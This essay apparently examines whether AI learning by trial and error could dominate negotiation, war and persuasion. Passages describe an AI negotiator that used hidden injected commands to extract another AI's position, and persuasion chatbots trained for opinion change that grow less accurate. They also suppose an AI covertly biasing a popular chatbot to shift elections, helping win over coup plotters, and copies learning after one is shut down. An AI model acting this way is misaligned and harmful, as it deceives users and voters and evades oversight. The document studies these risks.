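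ICBe is more useful for questions about individual moves, such as how often one state's mobilisation leads another to mobilise. Because it preserves the order of events, it can also show whether a government gave way after a threat alone or after a threat and a concession. It can't remove confounding, since governments choose whom to threaten. The labels are also uncertain, because even expert coders agreed on them only about 65% of the time.

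### From selling a chair to ending a war

Negotiation is a more promising case, because even a small bargain is a complete episode with a result. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. Entrants first practised on simpler sales, such as selling a used lamp. The AI negotiators then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a chair, a tenancy and a job. In the chair sale, one side's gain was the other's loss. The tenancy and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them.

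Another language model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm negotiators reached agreement more often, so they earned more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. But they got less from the deals they made, while dominant negotiators got more. The negotiator that claimed the most value sent messages with hidden commands that made the other AI reveal its position. The AIs it negotiated with rated it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation, protected its plans from such tricks, and reached a deal 81% of the time.

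People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, so the study doesn't show that warmth itself caused the extra agreements. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models. But the competition measured skill well. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per entrant, more than the number of peace talks any diplomat takes part in, were usually enough for the same entrant to win at least 95% of simulated competitions.

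*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate competition that included negotiating several deals and managing a supply chain. This is closer to diplomacy, because the value of one deal can depend on another. For example, a factory that buys parts at a good price gains nothing if it can't sell what it makes from them.

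Some lessons from small bargains do apply to peace talks. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt cared most about regaining the Sinai Peninsula, and Israel about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. They agreed that Egypt would get the land back but keep most of its forces out. The same kind of trade helped both sides in the tenancy negotiations.

However, the sale of a chair is over once the buyer has paid, while a peace agreement has to hold for years. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that from 1940 to 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter argues that the main obstacle in civil wars is that neither side can safely disarm, even when both can think of terms they would accept. Skill at finding terms would not remove that obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues tested only single encounters and note that the value of warmth might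 change when the same parties meet repeatedly.

In January 1973 the United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in Paris after more than four years of talks. A negotiation tournament would have scored this as a deal, but the fighting hardly stopped, and North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon in April 1975.

### Winning the battles in Vietnam

American forces rarely lost a large battle in Vietnam. About 300 Americans died in the Ia Drang campaign of 1965, and the American side estimated that more than 3,500 North Vietnamese did. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, believed that his troops could kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. More than 58,000 Americans died in the war, and Vietnam's government later put communist military deaths at about 1.1 million.

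The battles did not add up to an American victory, partly because the communists could usually decide how often to fight. A review for President Nixon in 1969 found that they chose the time and place of about three-quarters of the battles. Suppose 100 communist soldiers and ten Americans die in each battle, and the communists can replace 100,000 soldiers a year. They can then fight 1,000 battles a year indefinitely, killing 10,000 Americans each year. If the Americans learn to kill twice as many enemy soldiers per battle, the communists can fight half as often. American deaths fall to 5,000 a year, but the war continues. About 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year, so the outcome depended heavily on which government gave up first.

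In Vietnam, the Americans measured progress by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to exaggerate. In a 1974 survey of generals who had served there, 61% said body counts were often inflated. Ukraine confirms the strikes it records, which makes exaggeration harder, but it also rewards units for those strikes. A drone unit, or an AI trained to maximise its score, might therefore choose targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter more.

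In 1975 an American colonel, Harry Summers, told a North Vietnamese officer that North Vietnam had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield, and the officer replied that this might be true but was irrelevant. Some historians argue that the United States had largely won the Vietnam War by the early 1970s and that South Vietnam fell because Congress cut its aid. Even if they are right, a political choice in Washington decided the war, and better fighting would not necessarily have changed that choice.

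### A campaign in which the parts did add up

In the Second World War, German submarines tried to cut off Britain's supplies by sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues studied records of convoys from 1941 and 1942. Convoys with an average of 32 ships lost 2.5% of their ships, and convoys with an average of 54 lost only 1.1%. Submarines sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. A large convoy also needed fewer escorts per ship, because doubling the number of ships lengthens the perimeter by only about 41%. The Allies switched to larger convoys, and they also had better radar, more aircraft and decoded German messages. In May 1943 Germany lost 41 submarines and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic.

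The Allies' aim in this campaign was to get cargo to port, and the amount that arrived was a total of many small results. When the submarines stopped attacking, more cargo arrived. The communists in Vietnam, by contrast, kept their army when they stopped attacking and could return later. An AI that was very good at engagements would therefore help most in campaigns like the one in the Atlantic. Air defence is another example, because each Shahed drone that Ukraine shoots down can't hit a power station.

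A large enough advantage in engagements could also make up for mediocre strategy. In the example at the start of this section, a correlation of 0.01 reduced the army's chance of winning the war to 58%. If the army had a 60% chance of winning each engagement instead of 51%, its chance of winning the war would be about 98% again, even with the correlation. In 1991 an American-led coalition fought so much better than Iraq's army that it drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in a ground war of only 100 hours. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but American troops then spent much of the next eight years fighting insurgents.

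## How much does persuasion improve when every message can be tested?

An election is more like the Battle of the Atlantic than the war in Vietnam because success is easier to measure. Whoever wins the most votes usually takes office. There have been too few elections to show which campaigns work, but a campaign can test a single message by showing it to thousands of randomly chosen people. Trial and error is easier in persuasion than in any other part of politics, so if practice can make someone dominant in politics, the signs should appear in persuasion first.

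### How a message test works

Suppose a campaign has made five advertisements and can afford to broadcast one. It hires a testing firm, which recruits people online and asks about their age, party and opinions. Software then randomly assigns each person to watch one of the five advertisements or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Afterwards each person rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate, and the firm converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. An advertisement's effect is the average rating from people who saw it minus the average from those who saw the placebo. Because the software assigns the videos at random, confounding can't explain the difference.

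The campaign then broadcasts the advertisement with the best result. If the true effects of advertisements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the test measures each one with a random error of standard deviation *s*, the winner beats an advertisement chosen at random by an average of

m × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

Here *m* depends on the number of advertisements and is about 1.16 for five. A perfect test has no error, so the gain with five advertisements is about 1.16τ. If all advertisements work equally well, τ is zero and there is no gain from testing.

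### What campaigns usually achieve

Field experiments measure the effect of campaigning on real voters. Researchers choose at random which people a campaign will visit, phone or write to, and later ask everyone how they voted. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine of their own, mostly on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

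They argue that by election day most voters have already heard everything they care to remember, and rely on party labels for the rest. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, which have no party labels to follow. They also persuaded people many months before a general election, but the effect faded before the vote, and repeating the same approach close to election day usually failed. The other side's replies can't explain the lack of effect in general elections, because an opponent would not know which voters the researchers had picked.

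One exception supports testing. A canvassing organisation ran large experiments early in the election cycle, found groups of voters who responded, and moved its canvassers to them. This seems to have worked, though only in some elections.

Kalla and Broockman had less evidence about advertising. In a 2020 paper, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments. The average advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were small regardless of who paid for the advertisement, who watched it, or whether it attacked or promoted a candidate. If advertisements are all about equally weak, testing them to choose the best one would improve persuasion only slightly.

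### How much do advertisements differ?

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) had enough data to estimate τ. It analysed 146 experiments that the testing firm Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The data included every experiment of this kind in the firm's archive, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

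The table uses the corrected 2018 spread from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The last column applies the formula above to a test of five advertisements with an error of 0.5 points. Such a test would need about 1,600 viewers per advertisement if people's answers vary by 20 points after accounting for their earlier opinions.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Spread of true effects (τ) | Expected effect of the test's winner |
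|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Testing would therefore have made an advertisement about two-thirds more persuasive in 2018, and about a fifth more persuasive in the 2020 presidential race, which had the highest stakes.

Campaigns could not have got these gains from theory. Research assistants recorded whether each advertisement was negative, offered new facts, tried to make viewers angry or used testimonials, among other features that scholars and consultants consider important. According to the errata, all the features together accounted for 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the smaller races of 2020 and none in the presidential race. The first two figures, though respectable, describe how well the features fit known results.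 Features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in 2020, so a consultant who had learned what worked in 2018 would have had to learn it afresh. A campaign can find out what works within weeks by testing its advertisements.

Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a campaign should spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing. Several members of the team worked for Swayable, which sells such tests. The simulations assume that the advertisements that do best in a survey also do best on television.

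Effects in surveys are much larger than effects on real voters. In the smaller races of 2020, the average advertisement raised support by 1.51 points in a survey when researchers counted each answer as a vote for or against. They estimated the equivalent effect in the field at 0.015 points, about a hundredth as large. People in a survey have to watch the advertisement, and they answer minutes later, before they can forget it or hear a reply. Voters at home may be cooking while it plays, and may have seen a dozen other political advertisements that evening.

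Even so, a small effect can matter in a close race. In Florida in 2000, an advertisement with an effect of 0.015 percentage points that reached all six million voters would have won about 900 votes. An advertisement a third more persuasive would have won 300 more. If those 300 people had otherwise voted for the opponent, the margin would have changed by 600 votes, which is more than the 537 by which Bush won.

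### Copying good messages or learning from results?

AI developers can use the same kind of test to train a model, then compare learning from results directly with imitation. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at Meta, Facebook's owner. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. The tool first used a language model that Meta had trained to imitate well-written examples.

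To train a replacement, AdLlama, Meta collected pairs of old advertisements that had the same picture and target audience but different text, and noted which text a larger share of viewers had clicked on. From these pairs it built a reward model, a second AI system that gives any text a score *r*. AdLlama then practised writing advertisements, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase the average of

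r − βD − αL

where *D* measures how far AdLlama has moved from the model it started as and *L* is the length of the text. The weights β and α discourage strange or long-winded text that happens to score well.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, which is enough to raise a rate of 3% to about 3.2%. Both models were built on the same small language model, so the difference came from their training. But advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and some of the improvement may have come from giving Facebook more versions to choose from.

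Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made a similar comparison in politics. In experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 language models argued for one side of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not heard the arguments.

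The team tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The other method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

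Model size mattered less than post-training. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. However, the reward model added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because the 12 replies it chose from were too similar.

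The chatbots became more persuasive mainly by making more factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy is predictable when training rewards changing people's opinions, since a false claim that convinces someone scores as well as a true one.

Training on results doesn't always improve on imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a small model became more persuasive when it imitated persuasive arguments, but further training on which arguments had changed more minds produced no detectable gain. The test had 835 participants, too few to detect a small improvement. The rankings of arguments used in that training were also probably noisy, because they came from individual people's changes of opinion, whereas thousands of people had seen each of Meta's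 advertisements.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

Chatbots have recently become more persuasive than professional advertisements in surveys. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Better models are one explanation, but the newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much per conversation as those in the earlier study's second experiment.

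The amount written seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000. The chatbots still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised about three times as much for Save the Children when people could give away part of a £1 bonus.

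The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each one. The chatbots replied almost instantly with 294 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and tied with the debaters. So the chatbots seem to have won through speed and knowledge more than through a deeper understanding of people. The chatbots had no special training in persuasion, but the researchers told them to rely on information because that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

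Forty-three of the debaters also spent eight hours practising against the chatbot, seeing how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and reading what the chatbot would have said instead. Their results improved by one point, which could easily have been luck, though feedback would be of little help if their main obstacle was typing speed.

### Chatbots in real campaigns

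Hause Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on voters before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. The effects were smaller in the United States, where voters had already heard a lot about both candidates. The participants had agreed to talk to the AI and knew that it would try to persuade them (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*).

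Few voters will chat with a political bot without being paid. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues bought Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat with one. When the advertisement offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. They estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

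That comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that a video is only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, while the chatbot is equally effective in both. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts the team consulted, and the median estimate was 14%. At 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. If the same 14% applied to the chatbot, a vote won by chatbot would cost more than $340.

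A larger trial took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, when a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters and invited them to question a chatbot. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, which is again about 0.9%. If each conversation raised the chance of a vote for Taylor by 10 points, the chatbot won her about 1,000 votes. Taylor won easily, so those votes can't have decided the race.

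By the autumn, a growing number of congressional campaigns were using AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One was run by Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is otherwise "pretty against AI". Most consultants were more cautious. The American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026) found that they still used AI mostly for internal work such as drafting proposals and summarising research.

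The Democrats' large gains in November don't show whether any of this worked, because campaigns chose where to use it. A campaign could find out by texting a random half of its list and comparing the two halves. Researchers tested ordinary political texts this way and found that they raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

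### Clicks, opinions and votes

Systems trained on tests improve at whatever the tests measure. Meta measured clicks because purchases were too rare to learn from, and political campaigns measure survey answers because each person votes once, in secret. A message that does well on clicks or survey answers may do badly at winning purchases or votes.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a strategy that is good at changing opinions can be poor at getting people to act. In its second study, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions, and a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot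 in the first study, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05). The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. A campaign that chose messages by how much they changed opinions could therefore pick a poor one for getting supporters to vote.

Effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This fading is a reason to talk to voters as late as possible, but Kalla and Broockman found that late contact in general elections usually has no effect. Their experiments predate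 chatbots, and it isn't clear whether a chatbot would do better in the last week of a campaign.

Opponents can run tests too. If two campaigns each show one advertisement, and testing raises its effect from 1.2 points to 1.6 for both, neither gains on the other. But if one campaign can afford to show its advertisement twice as often, and this doubles the effect, testing increases its lead from 1.2 points to 1.6. This is why Hewitt and colleagues expect testing to increase the influence of money.

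Opponents in a real race also reply, but the chatbot experiments had no opponents. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, and false claims persuaded them about as well. In a real race, the other side and the press would have a strong reason to point out the false claims. An AI trained on conversations without an opponent would not have learned which claims still persuade people after being challenged.

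### Can persuasion win power?

The evidence so far suggests that testing moderately improves messages and that chatbots persuade better than people, but that both matter less than getting voters' attention. Campaigns have to buy that attention, unlike companies whose chatbots people already use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

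In the experiments, an effect of 1.9 points remained after several months. If one chatbot had that effect on 20 million American voters who discussed an election with it, it would shift 380,000 votes, enough to reverse a close presidential election if they fell in the right states. This estimate assumes that people seeking help from a chatbot are as easy to persuade as paid participants. An AI that controlled such a chatbot could also run millions of message tests without recruiting anyone, but it would have to keep the bias hidden from users, journalists and rival companies.

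Many contests for power depend on a few people instead of millions. Someone planning a coup has to win over particular officers, and can't first test messages on thousands of people like them. In the experiments, 48% of people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. If a plot needed five officers, and each was as easy to persuade as those participants, a chatbot would win over all five about 2.5% of the time. Real officers would have far more to lose than someone answering questions about public policy, and the first to refuse could report the plot.

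## What does it cost to learn strategy by trying it in the real world?

A chatbot can move on to another voter after failing to persuade one, but a coup plotter who approaches the wrong officer may be imprisoned before he can try a second.

Learning by trial and error requires exploration, which means trying an action to find out what it does, even though another action looks better. A Go program can explore freely because losing a game does it no harm. In war and politics, a failed trial can destroy whoever attempts it. Even a trial that the learner survives may do more damage than the lesson is worth, or show an opponent what to guard against.

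### Surviving the lesson

A plotter with an even chance of surviving each coup attempt has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of surviving ten. Detecting a ten-point advantage of one strategy over another takes about 780 trials, and even with only a 1% risk of ruin in each trial, the chance of getting through them all is about 0.04%.

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) recorded what happened to national leaders in the year after they lost office, for 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left under the normal rules, for example after losing an election, 8% went into exile, went to prison or died violently. Among those who lost power through a coup, a revolt, an assassination or a foreign invasion, the figure was 80%: 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died. The deaths presumably include leaders who lost office by being assassinated. Defeat in a war or a crisis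 made a violent or illegal removal more likely, but had no clear effect on removal under the normal rules.

Before Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, coups had overthrown many of the first leaders of independent African states. Powell and Chacha found that all the overthrown leaders ended up in prison, in exile or dead.

We have less evidence about plotters who fail. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* notes that they risk prison, exile or death, and that their families sometimes suffer too. It argues that plotters therefore wait until they have some assurance of success. If so, the success rate of about 50% in recorded coups overestimates the chances of someone who tries one just to see what happens.

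Some plotters do get a second chance. Hitler spent about a year in custody after his failed coup in Munich in 1923, and decided to seek power through elections instead. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, spent two years in prison and won the presidency in 1998. Such cases are famous because the plotters came back, so we can learn little from them about how often that happens.

A failed attempt to overthrow a ruler also changes the problem for whoever tries next, because the ruler often uses it as a reason to take more power. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a referendum the following year gave President Erdoğan wider powers. Anyone planning another coup there could not have relied on lessons from the 2016 attempt.

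Fear of punishment doesn't always make leaders cautious. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders make concessions more readily when they are less likely to lose office as a result and when losing office is less dangerous. A leader who already expects a violent overthrow has little more to lose from a reckless war. Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 while parts of Uganda's army were in revolt, and he lost power the next year. Many of the boldest experiments may therefore come from desperate leaders, which is another selection effect. Their failures don't show how the same moves would have worked for a secure government.

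### A theorem about curiosity

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general version of the plotter's problem. The agent takes one action at a time, observes what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody restarts it after a mistake. It doesn't know which world it is in and can't rule out any whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

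Suppose this agent is certain to become optimal eventually, whichever of these worlds it is in. If V* is the expected future reward from the best possible behaviour in its current position, and V is the expected reward from its own behaviour, this means that

V* − V → 0

as time goes on. The theorem says that such an agent will, with probability 1, either suffer destruction or reach a point where it no longer has any recognisable way of bringing its destruction about. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can't possibly harm itself has usually lost a great deal of freedom. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital that doesn't let patients have pens.

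The proof starts from the possibility that the agent gave up too soon. Say it tries some action nine times and then never again. There is a possible world in which everything so far would have looked the same, but a tenth try would have brought the highest reward forever. In that world, giving up would be a terrible mistake. To be sure of becoming optimal everywhere, the agent has to keep coming back to every action. If one of them has a chance of at least ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most

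(1 − ε)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For the plotter, ε was one half.

An agent that falls into a trap still counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly the highest reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also concerns an unlimited future, so it can't be used to estimate how soon disaster would come. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any situation to any other. This assumption holds for a program that can start a new game of Go, but not for a government that has started a nuclear war.

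The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action gives either 1 or nothing. There is a one-in-four chance that the second action gives 1 from the start, a one-in-four chance that it begins to at some unknown later time, and an even chance that it never does. An agent that weighs these possibilities by their probability should try the second action once at the start, because doing so is worth about 0.59 on average. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action, so the agent stops exploring, even if the second action would have begun to give 1 at step 101.

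Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor act. When it chooses for itself, it takes the action it estimates is best. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. In a simple simulated world, Mentee did better than a weak mentor.

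The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but must be someone who would avoid disaster. This is hard to check in strategy, because every leader of a nuclear state has so far avoided nuclear war, and some may just have been lucky. Letting people veto an AI's plans might not be enough either. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous plans are so complicated that a mentor would never think of trying them and might not recognise the danger if an AI proposed one.

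Other researchers have proposed that an agent practise in simulations, or take only actions it can probably undo. Governments have long tried something like the second approach.

### Smaller and cheaper trials

A government that wants to know whether a rival will fight can seize something small and see how the rival responds. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes how a state can gain ground through a series of such steps. Each step is a fait accompli, a change made without the adversary's consent, which the adversary must then accept or try to reverse.

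The political scientist Dan Altman has collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, his data show that before 1945 attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in grey areas, such as islands between two countries or places where the border was unclear. Seizures there were less likely to provoke a war.

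Some of these gains have involved very little bloodshed. According to an interview in the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, when Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles of territory, two million citizens and most of its navy, but suffered only one casualty.

Some land grabs have gone badly wrong. In April 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain to protest but not to fight. Britain retook them in June. About 650 Argentines died, and the head of the government, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days and later went to prison. In slides from NSI (2018), a research company, Altman judged that a miscalculated land grab was probably the most likely way the United States would end up at war with Russia or China.

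A series of successes can make such a miscalculation more likely. Suppose a defender will fight over exactly one of ten pieces of territory, and the attacker thinks each is equally likely. The first seizure has a 10% chance of starting a war. If the defender accepts the first five, the sixth has a 20% chance, and if it accepts eight, the ninth has a 50% chance. The attacker may feel safer after each success, although the next attempt is more dangerous. An attacker who wasn't sure that the defender would fight at all could reasonably be somewhat reassured by these successes, but they would still be weak evidence about the next step.

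Between 1936 and March 1939, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland and took Austria and most of Czechoslovakia without a war. He seems to have expected Britain and France to back down over Poland too. But his occupation of Prague had convinced the British government that he would not stop, and it had promised to defend Poland.

However, some land grabs aren't meant to test the other side. Altman and Lee argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that since 1945 people have more often seized territory to be seen seizing it, often because officers wanted to advance their careers. A government that treats such a seizure as a carefully planned test may misjudge what its rival wants.

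Governments can also experiment in other people's wars. During the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, Germany sent an air force unit, the Condor Legion, to fight for Franco's Nationalists. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, later testified that he had wanted to test his pilots and aircraft. About 300 Germans died, in a war that killed hundreds of thousands of Spaniards. German fighter pilots learned to fly in loose pairs instead of tight groups of three. The looser formation still gave them an advantage over British pilots in 1940.

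The Soviet Union fought on the other side in Spain and drew a worse lesson. Its tanks had often attacked without infantry and suffered heavy losses. Partly for this reason, it broke up its large tank corps in 1939. The next year, after German tanks had helped conquer France, it began to build new ones. Spain had let countries test equipment and small-unit tactics without fighting a major war, but that single war was a poor guide to how tank armies would perform in a much bigger one.

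Sponsors who want to hide their part in a war learn even less. Soviet pilots secretly flew for the communist side in the Korean War, but Moscow kept them away from the front line and the sea so that the Americans could not capture any of them. As a result, they got little practice supporting ground troops.

### When the opponent learns too

Russia's easy success in Crimea also warned Ukraine, whose army was far stronger eight years later. An opponent can learn from a failed attempt too, sometimes more than the side that made it. For example, companies that caught people running recent influence campaigns have published what they found.

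In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused, but the campaign went ahead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that the campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

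The operators apparently learned something from this, because in November they began using a more natural Japanese version of their hashtag. But the user had also asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports that described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI banned the user and published the details, so the platforms and the targets learned about the larger effort as well as the hashtag.

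OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes other operators who planned to learn by trial and error. They probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, and they posed as Americans who blamed data centres for high electricity bills. In one of their reports, they planned to keep testing different topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, much as American campaigns test advertisements. They also studied how Facebook catches fake accounts and planned to keep backups. But the posts OpenAI found were on X, and most drew little or no response, so the operators could learn little from them about which messages worked. A larger audience would have provided better data but also made discovery more likely.

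Even a minor use of AI can expose a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts Russian users had written with ChatGPT. The posts led investigators to a fake research institute with a website, a list of supposed experts and an index that rated countries' sovereignty in ways that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

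Exposure can also undo an apparent success. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. Romanian intelligence agencies then reported that a coordinated campaign on TikTok had promoted him. The constitutional court cancelled the election, and the authorities barred Georgescu from the 2025 rerun. People still dispute how much the campaign contributed to his result and who was behind it, but the Romanian authorities would now be looking for the same method if anyone tried it again.

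Some campaigns continue after they are exposed. In May 2025 Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, attributed 77 operations since August 2023 to one Russian network, which had kept operating even though researchers had repeatedly exposed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

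These reports are also a biased sample, since they cover only the campaigns that somebody caught. A campaign that tested its messages quietly and succeeded would not appear in them. OpenAI sees mainly what its own users do, and it has an interest in showing that it catches them. Still, the reports show that operators who can carry on after losing accounts can keep experimenting for years, unlike a plotter who needs secrecy until the day of the coup.

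### What changes when the learner has many copies?

An AI could avoid some of these limits by running many copies of itself. In a 2023 essay, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that copies of a model can pool what they learn because they are all the same neural network. Developers can use each copy's experience to calculate small changes to the network's parameters, then combine the changes and apply them to every copy. Steinhardt estimated that a model in 2030 could learn as much in one day as a person would in 2,500 years.

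Companies already do this on a smaller scale. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company updated it several times a day based on which suggestions users accepted. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

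Programmers accept or reject an AI's edit within seconds. Copies of the AI that negotiated contracts or settled complaints would wait days or weeks for results, but they could still learn a lot about when people bluff and what makes them give way. No diplomat could get that much practice, and almost none of it would be dangerous, because each copy would just be doing its job. But the bargains would be small, and a million copies working in the same month would see only one month of history, with the same governments and the same economy.

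A human plotter can't learn anything more after a fatal mistake. But if one copy of an AI fails and its developer shuts it down, the other copies can continue, and they can learn from the failure if it becomes part of their training.

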